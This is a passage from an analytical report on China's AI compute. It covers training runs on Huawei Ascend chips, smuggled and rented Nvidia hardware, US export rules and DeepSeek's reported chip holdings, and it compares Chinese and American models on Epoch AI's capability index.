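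### The runs side by side

A dash means that the accounts above give no figure. Compute figures are estimates from the formula.

| Run | Stage on Chinese chips | Chips | Active weights | Tokens | Utilisation | Compute (FLOP) | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (April 2025) | Full training | 8,192 Ascends | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | Over 50% | 1.07 × 10^25 | Huawei |
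| Pangu Ultra MoE (May 2025) | Full training | About 6,000 Ascends | About 40 billion (inferred) | – | 30% | 3 × 10^24 per 100 days | Huawei |
| DeepSeek R2 (2025) | Training, not completed | Ascends | – | – | – | – | Unnamed people |
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | Some training, stage unclear | Ascends | – | – | – | – | Reuters |
| V4-Pro post-training (June 2026) | Post-training only | At least 1,000 910Cs | – | – | – | Probably far below 10^25 | Shenzhen government |
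| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | Full training | 50,000, probably Ascends | 48 billion | Over 35 trillion | About 17% (inferred) | 1.0 × 10^25 | Meituan |
| Seed-OSS (reported December 2026) | Pretraining | – | – | – | – | – | ByteDance |
| Xing 4.1 (November 2026) | Pretraining | 8,192 910Cs | 17 billion | – | – | 3.6 × 10^24 if 35 trillion tokens | China Telecom |

Full pretraining clearly works on chips with HBM2E, the memory in both the 910B and the 910C. Huang is right about this much. Huawei, Meituan and China Telecom have all pretrained large models on such chips, despite the bandwidth problem Patel describes. It is unlikely that all three invented their accounts, since two of them have released the weights and described the engineering at length.

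However, most of these chips are only partly Chinese. A teardown cited by Epoch AI confirmed that the 910C used TSMC's dies and South Korean memory. None of the accounts describes a large run on chips with CXMT's memory, which Huawei will increasingly have to rely on. The runs are evidence that Huawei's designs and networks can pretrain a model, but they are weak evidence on whether China can keep making the chips.

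### How mature Huawei's software is

Nvidia's customers program its chips through CUDA, a software platform that researchers have built on for nearly two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, includes a compiler and a library of operators, the basic calculations from which engineers assemble a model. According to *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (云, 2026), few Chinese teams pretrain on domestic chips because outside CUDA they have to solve the problems of operators, communication and cluster stability themselves again, and sometimes redesign the model too.

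*cmHC* (2026), from China Telecom's wider project, gives an idea of how much handwritten code can affect speed. It compares a single handwritten operator for one step of a model with the same step built from MindSpore's standard operators. On a 910C, the handwritten version ran 4.3 to 4.9 times as fast in the forward pass and 3.2 to 4.9 times as fast in the backward pass. Combining operators also speeds up Nvidia's chips, so the immaturity of Huawei's software doesn't account for the whole gain. But a team using CUDA is more likely to find that someone has already written the combined operator it needs.

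Whole training programs have improved in the same way. Hu and colleagues initially needed 36.4 seconds per batch to train on long texts with 1,024 chips. Giving up pipeline parallelism cut this to 31.8 seconds. Assigning each weight matrix's most compute-intensive update to one chip, instead of having several repeat it, cut it to 28.9 seconds, and reordering the attention calculations cut it to 24.5. The same hardware was then processing text nearly 50 per cent faster than at the start.

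China Telecom's team says its 910Cs initially trained at 60 per cent of the efficiency of Nvidia chips with the same arithmetic speed, and reached 93 per cent after tuning (量子位, *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开*, 2026). The 93 per cent is evidently a comparison with Nvidia, since no large run keeps chips at 93 per cent of their peak. The figure comes from a promotional livestream that 量子位, a Chinese technology outlet, helped to host, so it deserves some caution. Even if it is accurate, it was achieved by a large team with years of practice and help from Huawei. A new customer would be closer to the 60 per cent.

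Software for running models seems to be further along than software for training them. On 1 December DeepSeek released the program it uses to serve its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Chi and Xu report that the program generated 138 tokens a second for each user with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens. Huawei has also written a plug-in that lets vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, run on its chips. Serving is easier than training, partly because a fault in one group of chips doesn't interrupt all the others.

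### Reliability and memory

Reliability has needed as much work as speed. According to 杨, Meituan says it cut its daily failure rate by more than 70 per cent by handling communication errors better, recovering automatically and being able to continue with fewer chips. It also wrote operators that always give the same answer for the same input, so engineers could tell a hardware error from ordinary variation. Without a starting figure, the 70 per cent could mean a drop from ten failures a day to three or from a hundred to thirty.

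China Telecom puts its cluster's availability above 96 per cent, against about 90 per cent for the Nvidia cluster that trained Meta's Llama, and says it has cut recovery time from three hours to minutes. The comparison favours Huawei less than it appears to, because Meta's cluster had about twice as many chips and would have had more failures for that reason alone.

The reported obstacles include both memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Meituan named a lack of memory capacity as its main bottleneck, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. Hu and colleagues identify HBM bandwidth and vector arithmetic as two weak points of the 910C. Vector arithmetic handles steps such as normalisation that don't multiply large matrices. They adapted the model to suit the chip. A design with 45 layers and wider experts trained about 10 per cent faster than one with 60 layers and narrower experts, because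 it spent more of its time on the large matrix multiplications that the 910C does well.

The published measurements are nearly all about pretraining, but slow memory should hurt RL more than any other part of training. China Telecom describes a system that generates attempts on one group of chips while another updates the weights, and that can pause a long attempt and resume it with the updated model. That should reduce idle time, but it can't make the memory faster. Successful pretraining on HBM2E therefore doesn't settle whether a lab could also do a frontier-sized RL run on it.

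### How far these runs are from the frontier

The two largest runs each used about 10^25 FLOP. That is about a hundredth of the best guess for the largest models of 2026, and a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP that Anthropic gives as the upper figure for most of its recent models. It is also about half the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released more than three years before LongCat-2.0.

The training compute of the largest known run on Chinese chips also did not grow between April 2025 and June 2026, although Meituan used about six times as many accelerators as Huawei. One reason is that mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic per token, which is a sensible use of limited hardware. Lower utilisation and a shorter run probably account for the rest. Over the same period, training compute at the frontier kept growing several-fold a year.

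A longer run would have given Meituan more training compute, but not enough to close the gap. At the speed Meituan reported, its cluster would take nearly a year to perform 10^26 FLOP and more than nine years to perform 10^27. Reaching 10^27 in 100 days would require about 35 such clusters.

The record also suggests that 35 per cent utilisation was an optimistic assumption for a large mixture-of-experts model. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would take 420,000 910Cs at that rate, about 500,000 at Pangu Ultra MoE's 30 per cent, and about 870,000 at the 17 per cent inferred for LongCat-2.0. American labs also lose computing time, and Denain and Wu's assumed utilisation range for pretraining goes down to 15 per cent. But Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think Huawei's systems lose more. They estimate that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell system, delivers eight to ten times as much training per chip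 as a 910C or 950DT, although its raw arithmetic speed is only three to five times as high.

The same analysis contains the best argument for Huang. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion per token, and some Western commentators call it frontier-class. If it was trained on as many tokens as LongCat-2.0, its pretraining took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 950DTs could do that in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and failures. Epoch AI's production estimate for 2026 includes more than six times that many 950DTs. If a lab can get close to the frontier with so little compute, the training run it needs is not far beyond what Chinese chips have already done, although both the token count and the speed of the 950DT in a real run are guesses.

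A run of 10^27 FLOP would be a much larger step, and problems that hardly matter on a small cluster can become serious on a big one. Hu and colleagues found that background tasks on the host computers were delaying their chips. Separating those tasks from training raised throughput by 1 to 2 per cent on 512 chips, but by 5 to 10 per cent on 8,192.

Larger models can also have problems that smaller ones don't. China Telecom is now training models with more than a trillion weights on Ascends, and its team told 量子位 that one of them predicted text better than the 285-billion-weight model but scored worse on tests. The cause was small numerical differences between the software that trained the model and the software that ran it, though the smaller model had worked despite the same differences. Data that had caused no trouble at 285 billion weights also made training unstable at a trillion.

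## Adding the Nvidia chips Chinese labs own or rent

Most leading Chinese labs have avoided these difficulties by training on Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. They report that ByteDance and Tencent planned in 2025 to run models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Nvidia's chips also come with newer memory, so a lab with enough of them doesn't have to wait for CXMT. The H800 has HBM3, and the H200 and Blackwell have HBM3E, which no Chinese company yet makes in volume.

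Chinese labs have five sources of Nvidia compute: chips they bought before the US restricted them, the H20, the H200, smuggled chips, and chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures chips in H100-equivalents by their peak 8-bit speed, which is fair for pretraining but badly undercounts the H20.

### What Nvidia sold legally

The October 2022 controls stopped sales of the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia replaced them with the A800 and H800, which have slower links between chips, and sold those until the United States tightened the rules a year later. The best way to estimate how many of these older Nvidia chips China has is to subtract the other chips from the total. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had between 1.0 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Huawei's chips account for about 700,000 of these and Nvidia's H20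 for 220,000. That leaves between 100,000 and 300,000 H100-equivalents for the older chips, though a small error in the larger numbers would change this result a lot.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits, which restricted arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth. It does about 0.3 PFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, 15 per cent of an H100's speed. Its 96 GB of HBM3 moves 4 TB/s, a fifth more than the H100's memory. The H20 can therefore do about 74 operations for each byte it moves from memory, compared with 590 for the H100.

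In decode, where chips spend most of their time reading memory, an H20 can generate text slightly faster than an H100. But it reaches its arithmetic limit sooner, at about 37 simultaneous answers for a dense model with 8-bit weights, so it gains less from sharing weights among many users. With long contexts, most of the data read is caches rather than weights, and the H20 keeps its advantage. It is a poor chip for pretraining, since a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would take 1.1 million of them.

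China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began to require licences for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI puts their total computing power at 220,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.5 million chips at 0.15 H100-equivalents each. Their combined memory bandwidth is 5.9 million TB/s, equal to that of 1.8 million H100s and about 50 per cent more than that of all the Ascends Huawei is expected to make in 2026. This bandwidth is the strongest reason to doubt that slow memory prevents Chinese companies from serving users. The H20s could also generate the attempts for reinforcement learning (RL) while faster chips update the weights.

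Nvidia's H20 sales in China never recovered after April 2025. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s there in the quarter that ended that July. Washington lifted its restriction that month, but Beijing then restricted imports.

The H200 would have made a much bigger difference, because it matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that Blackwell clusters have only a 1.5-fold advantage over the H200 in training and are about equal to it in many kinds of inference. On that estimate, a Chinese lab with H200s could build a training cluster as capable as an American one by spending 50 per cent more. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also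 provide more computing power than Chinese companies owned or rented in total at the end of 2025.

The case-by-case licensing that began in January 2026 only partly eased the limits on sales to China, because exporters must show that the sales won't reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Beijing's treatment of the H20 had already shown that an American licence doesn't guarantee a sale. It is unclear how many H200s arrived before Nvidia stopped shipping them, and a lab can't plan next year's training around them.

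### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the compute located in China. About half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, so smuggling is also how Chinese labs get their newest hardware.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of the trade. After allowing for false or overstated allegations, this gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each handles, which gives 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from how much smuggling goes undetected. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro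 and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90 per cent of the first total, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations.

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on those cases. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, and that counts only the trade through Malaysia.

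Smuggling seems to have grown since then. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is about a million H100s, or two million H100-equivalents if the chips were all Blackwells. The report also finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, enough for roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents. Adding these to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives about 1.3 million, which is roughly consistent with the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, but the report infers that many of the servers contain AI chips because the average price, $350,000 to $450,000, is far too high for servers without them.

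### Renting chips abroad

Until November, a Chinese lab could train on Nvidia chips by renting them in Malaysia instead of smuggling them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Commerce Department decided in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A company could therefore legally rent Chinese customers access to chips it could not ship to them.

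Renting leaves fewer traces than importing, and estimates of its size are poor. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that legal, smuggled, domestic and rented chips total about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's analyst put smuggled chips at 452,000. Subtracting these and Epoch AI's 1.2 million for legal imports and domestic chips leaves about 1.1 million for rental. Given the range around the total, the real amount could be anywhere from a few hundred thousand to more than two million. That much was certainly available, since *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 could be rented.

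### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of this route. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that supplies "significant" compute to firms headquartered in China. The rule counts a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster among several buildings, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies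 to operators that take on Chinese customers after acquiring their chips. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

A separate provision requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The Bureau considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to be diverted.

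A lab can still rent chips up to the threshold, and 760 H100s running for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation would do about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1. But a run of 10^27 operations would need more than 200 such data centres with no links between them. Retailers and social media companies can keep using foreign chips for their recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show each user. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, since nothing leaves the country.

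Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have suspended loans for related projects.

The curbs could set Chinese labs back considerably. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on press reports, puts the American lead at nine months once the curbs have an effect, up from between three and six, and cites an article in The Information on the "dire future" facing Chinese AI companies. The rental rule would account for only part of the increase, because a simultaneous crackdown on smuggling and distillation would also contribute.

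### China's total and America's

The table adds the sources together as they stood at the end of 2025, before any H200 sales.

| Source | H100-equivalents | How firm the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | 700,000 | Based on production estimates that mostly agree |
| A100, A800 and H800 | 200,000 | By subtraction, 100,000 to 300,000 |
| H20 | 220,000 | Based on the value of imports |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million |
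| Rented abroad | 1.1 million | By subtraction, very uncertain |
| Total | 2.9 million | ChinaTalk's range is 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is bound to be close to ChinaTalk's because it uses ChinaTalk's rental figure. Chips from Huawei's Chinese rivals might add another 200,000. A second ChinaTalk article based its estimate on the work that China's AI industry does and also reached 2.8 million. Its author had not seen the first number, but describes the method as partly "vibes-based guessing", so the match is only mildly reassuring.

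Chinese-made chips made up about a quarter of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Judging Huang's claim by Huawei's output alone would therefore underestimate that compute roughly fourfold.

The United States still held about 75 per cent of the world's frontier AI capacity at the end of 2025, or about 15 million H100-equivalents, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). That is eight times the 1.8 million located in China and five times China's total with rented chips. The gap is growing, since 78 per cent of the compute that buyers acquired in the first half of 2026 went to the United States. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the compute, because many of its chips are slow.

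Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. They average 2.8 million H100-equivalents each, about as much as all of China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world total, excluding smuggled chips, which is less than any of the largest American cloud companies owns.

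In 2026 China will probably add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from its own factories and perhaps 600,000 through smuggling, which would bring the compute inside the country to around 3 to 3.5 million. Nvidia alone will probably make 23 million that year, most of which will go to America.

### Why no lab can use the national total

A training run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 165,000 H100s for 100 days. No Chinese lab has anything like the full 2.9 million H100-equivalents, which would be enough for 17 such runs at once. Blablová and Rahman describe an industry divided among dozens of developers, which Chinese state media call the "Hundred Model War", and Baidu's chief executive has complained that the country has too many language models.

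Much of the compute also serves customers. Suppose one company has a tenth of the national total, or 290,000 H100-equivalents. If half of that serves users and half of the rest runs experiments, about 70,000 remain to train the next big model, and a run of 10^27 FLOP on those would take nearly eight months. These fractions are illustrative, but a tenth is a generous estimate for most labs.

Those 70,000 chips would probably be of several kinds. When groups of chips share a batch, the faster groups have to wait for the slowest. An H100 using 8-bit numbers is about six times as fast as an A100 using 16-bit ones, so if both get the same amount of text, the H100 sits idle five-sixths of the time. Engineers can reduce the wait by giving the slower chips less work. Mixing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's is harder because the two need different software and round numbers slightly differently, and China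 Telecom found that small numerical differences can spoil a large model.

It also matters how much compute is in one place. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and should reach 141,000 early in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It is only 7 per cent as large as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger's Ascend chips would also have to train with 16-bit numbers, at half the speed these figures imply. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would therefore take more than 13 months there, even if Huawei used the site for nothing else. Colossus 2 could do the same run in about two weeks.

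The national compute total is a better guide to China's capacity for running models than for training them, since separate companies can each run copies of a model on whatever chips they have. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes this point by treating AI systems as "virtual employees". A country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many, even if its rival's best model is just as good.

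### What pooling would take

The Chinese government could decide to prioritize one training run over many others and gather chips for it. The smuggled chips and the older A100s, A800s and H800s came to about 860,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, all programmable with Nvidia's software. A fifth of those would be enough for 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or about two-fifths at the low end of both estimates. By this count, China already has the hardware for one training run the size of this year's largest, without relying on Huawei or CXMT.

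The Chinese state has experience planning computing on a national scale. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes East Data West Compute, a programme to build data centres in the energy-rich west for users in the east. But by 2023 China's capacity was spread over 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres, while a single training run needs computing power that is mostly concentrated in one place.

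Long-distance links might make up for that. In December 2025 China switched on a research network that joins 40 cities and is supposed to be 98 per cent as efficient as a single data centre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post. That figure is uncertain because efficiency depends on how often the sites have to communicate. The corrections to a model's 700 billion weights take up 1.4 TB at 16 bits each. Sending them over a link of one terabit a second takes 11 seconds, and a large cluster may process a whole batch faster than that. The sites can instead train separately for hundreds of batches and then average their results. This needs far less communication, but the model may learn less from the same text.

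Moving the chips to one place would be more reliable. About 165,000 H100s would need a site with roughly 250 megawatts of power, which China could easily supply. Taking the chips from their owners would be harder. ByteDance, Alibaba and other owners would lose chips that earn them money and train their own models, and companies with smuggled hardware have reason to keep quiet about it. The government would also have to choose which lab's engineers run the project, and the other labs would have less compute for experiments that might produce good ideas. The government couldn't take the rented chips, because they are in other countries and mostly belong to foreign companies.

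The number of pooled chips would also have to grow every year. Nesov projects that the largest training runs of 2027 will use 6 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take about a million H100-equivalents running for 100 days. That is around a third of all the AI compute likely to be in China at the end of 2026, including the H20s and the slow-memory Ascends.

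## Comparing the estimate with results and the labs' own accounts

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, seems to have less than 1 per cent of the compute available to Chinese companies. The evidence comes from leaked transcripts. According to Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, Liang spent nearly four hours with prospective investors in May 2026, and transcripts of the meeting spread across the Chinese internet in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcripts are authentic.

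### What DeepSeek has and what it wants

According to extracts in 赵's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If these are H100-equivalents running with 8-bit numbers at 35 per cent utilisation, they would take about 12 weeks to do 10^26 operations and more than two years to do 10^27. DeepSeek could therefore match the training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but only if it used every chip for a single run.

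Liang thought the largest models use about 800 billion weights for each token, while Chinese ones use tens of billions. He said that training one of the largest would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, excluding research. In 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, the GB300s would do 7.6 × 10^26 operations and the Ascends 6 × 10^26, both close to the best guess of 10^27 for this year's largest models. But Liang has no inside view of American labs, and he may have relied on the same rumours as everyone else. His figures must also cover more than basic pretraining, because a model with 800 billion active weights would need only 1.7 × 10^26 operations to train on 35 trillion tokens, the number used for LongCat-2.0.

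Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. That is 8 per cent of the 200,000 Liang said he needed. The 20,000 H-equivalents probably don't include these chips, since he expected the 950 systems in the second half of the year. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that, according to the minutes, the main constraint is Huawei's production capacity, not its technology or software. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of the 950DT this year, so one lab would need more than 60 per cent of them to reach 200,000.

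Liang equated the 16,000 Ascends with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think that four-to-one ratio is about right for running models, because they estimate that a GB300 generates 2.9 to 3.3 times as much text as an Ascend 950DT. For training, they put the ratio at eight or ten to one, so matching 50,000 GB300s would take 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends, at least twice as many as Liang said.

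The same 16,000 Ascend chips look much more useful for serving customers than for training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that DeepSeek's paid services process 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. They estimate that the chips could handle 3 to 5 trillion a day with V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if most of the work went to the smaller V4-Flash. So DeepSeek could have nearly enough compute for its current customers but far too little for a frontier training run.

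Money is also a constraint. DeepSeek had just raised $7.4 billion, and Zhang reports that Liang said even spending all of it on compute would not be enough to train a model of the largest size. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, 50,000 B300-class chips would cost $2 billion and 200,000 950DTs would cost $4 billion, so Liang's statement makes sense only if he was also counting data centres, experiments or the premium on restricted chips. If the final run takes a fifth of a project's compute, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest, the Nvidia chips for the whole project would cost about $10 billion.

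### How far to trust the transcript

Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, note that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. But their sources said that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. The transcript is therefore unlikely to be a complete fabrication, though this doesn't confirm any particular number.

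Other reports support the general picture. Two people told The Information that Liang had described training on domestic chips as a major priority and expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter (*DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*). When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it said publicly that it expected to cut V4-Pro's price as Huawei made more 950s (Fortune, 2026). That is consistent with chip supply limiting how much DeepSeek can sell.

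Liang had reasons to emphasise the shortage. He was asking for money, and the shortage gave him a way to show investors what their money would buy. It also let him explain why DeepSeek trails American labs without blaming its researchers. His claim to have achieved comparable results with a twentieth of America's compute advertised DeepSeek's efficiency, and his praise for Huawei would have pleased the state fund among the investors. But according to ChinaTalk, he also said rivals needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He is unlikely to have invented that, since it could damage DeepSeek's reputation.

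Liang's explanation of the gap is not entirely consistent. Zhang quotes him as attributing all differences in talent, models and applications to compute. But in the translation that The Low Down (2026) published, Liang said that the shortage of high-quality labelled data was mainly a matter of time, and that neither money nor chips limited how fast DeepSeek could fix it. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labelling.

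### Other executives

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He was speaking at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Lin also said meeting daily demand took the vast majority of his company's compute, while OpenAI and others were putting enormous amounts into next-generation research.

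A gap of 10 to 100 times is much larger than the national gap of five to eight times, but the two are compatible because a few American labs hold so much of their country's compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI alone was using 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at least 100 times what Liang said DeepSeek had. Lin had a reason to complain, since his team competed with Alibaba's customers for chips, but his complaint was about having too little compute left for research. That would be a problem even for a lab with enough compute for its next training run.

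The most recent complaint comes from Yan Junjie, founder of MiniMax. Chi and Xu report that on 6 December he gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited compute had been the biggest constraint in building it. His team had redesigned the model so that only about 0.2 per cent of the data enters its attention calculations, and he claimed a 55-fold gain in overall efficiency in two months. Yan was promoting a product, and a low mark makes the stronger version he promised sound more impressive. But Chi and Xu were writing in a state-run newspaper to celebrate China's progress with domestic chips, so they had little reason to exaggerate a shortage.

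Most of the reassuring statements come from Huawei. In February 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that his worries about the supply of advanced chips had eased, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That August a Huawei board member, Tao Jingwen, said that companies led by Huawei should already be able to largely overcome the compute bottleneck and that Chinese models were on par with American ones, Geopolitechs reports. In November Ren predicted an oversupply of computing power, according to Caixin Global (2025). Huawei sells these chips, and by September 2026 it was admitting that supply could not keep up with demand.

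Chip buyers say they are short of chips, while chip sellers, including Huang, say China has plenty. A complaint of shortage is also weak evidence on its own, because American labs run short too. Fortune notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have raised prices and limited use to cope with demand. Liang's and Lin's statements are more useful because they include figures, and the gap those figures describe is far too large to dismiss as ordinary grumbling.

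### The compute behind DeepSeek's best-known model

People often misread DeepSeek's published training cost. The company reported that training its V3 model in 2024 cost $5.576 million, assuming $2 per hour for each H800. That is about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips running for 58 days. In *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee, Allen points out that the figure covers only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it.

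The number is still a useful check on utilisation. Epoch AI puts V3's training compute at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which works out to about 0.34 PFLOP/s per chip, or 17 per cent of an H800's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. The utilisation inferred for LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips is the same. So low utilisation is not limited to Huawei chips, and 35 per cent may be too high for DeepSeek's present Nvidia chips. At 17 per cent, DeepSeek's 20,000 H-equivalents would take nearly six months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

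### The measured lag

Epoch AI measures models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A simple average would treat easy and hard tests alike. The ECI instead estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

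Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This gap is the time since American models first reached the level that Chinese models have now. The time Chinese models will need to reach today's American level can be longer if American progress speeds up.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, seemed to have nearly closed the gap. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also ranked third on the index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this put K3 only about a month and a half behind.

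K3 looks weaker on the ECI. From the first scores available, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3, with a 90 per cent range of 153.9 to 158.2. That is between two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 covered vision or agent tasks and none covered demanding mathematics. On FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics test, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Agent tasks and short coding problems also make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. K3 was therefore close to the frontier in coding but some months behind overall.

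American models have since moved well ahead. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. If Moonshot has kept improving at the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 calculated, its best model would now score about 161. Based on scaling01's conversion of Anthropic's own scores, Mythos Preview reached that level in April, so Moonshot would be about eight months behind in early December. At the same pace, Moonshot would reach 174 in November 2027, a year after Fable 5.2. A measured score for a newer Chinese model would be better evidence than this extrapolation.

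### Whether a lag of months means enough compute

A lag of five to eight months can support Huang's view, because it suggests that Chinese labs had enough compute to reach each level soon after the American labs did, even with a small fraction of their hardware. Epoch AI's estimates show how little training compute some Chinese labs used. The table lists these estimates and adds Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3.

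| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of compute figure | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident estimate | 139 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 139 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 |
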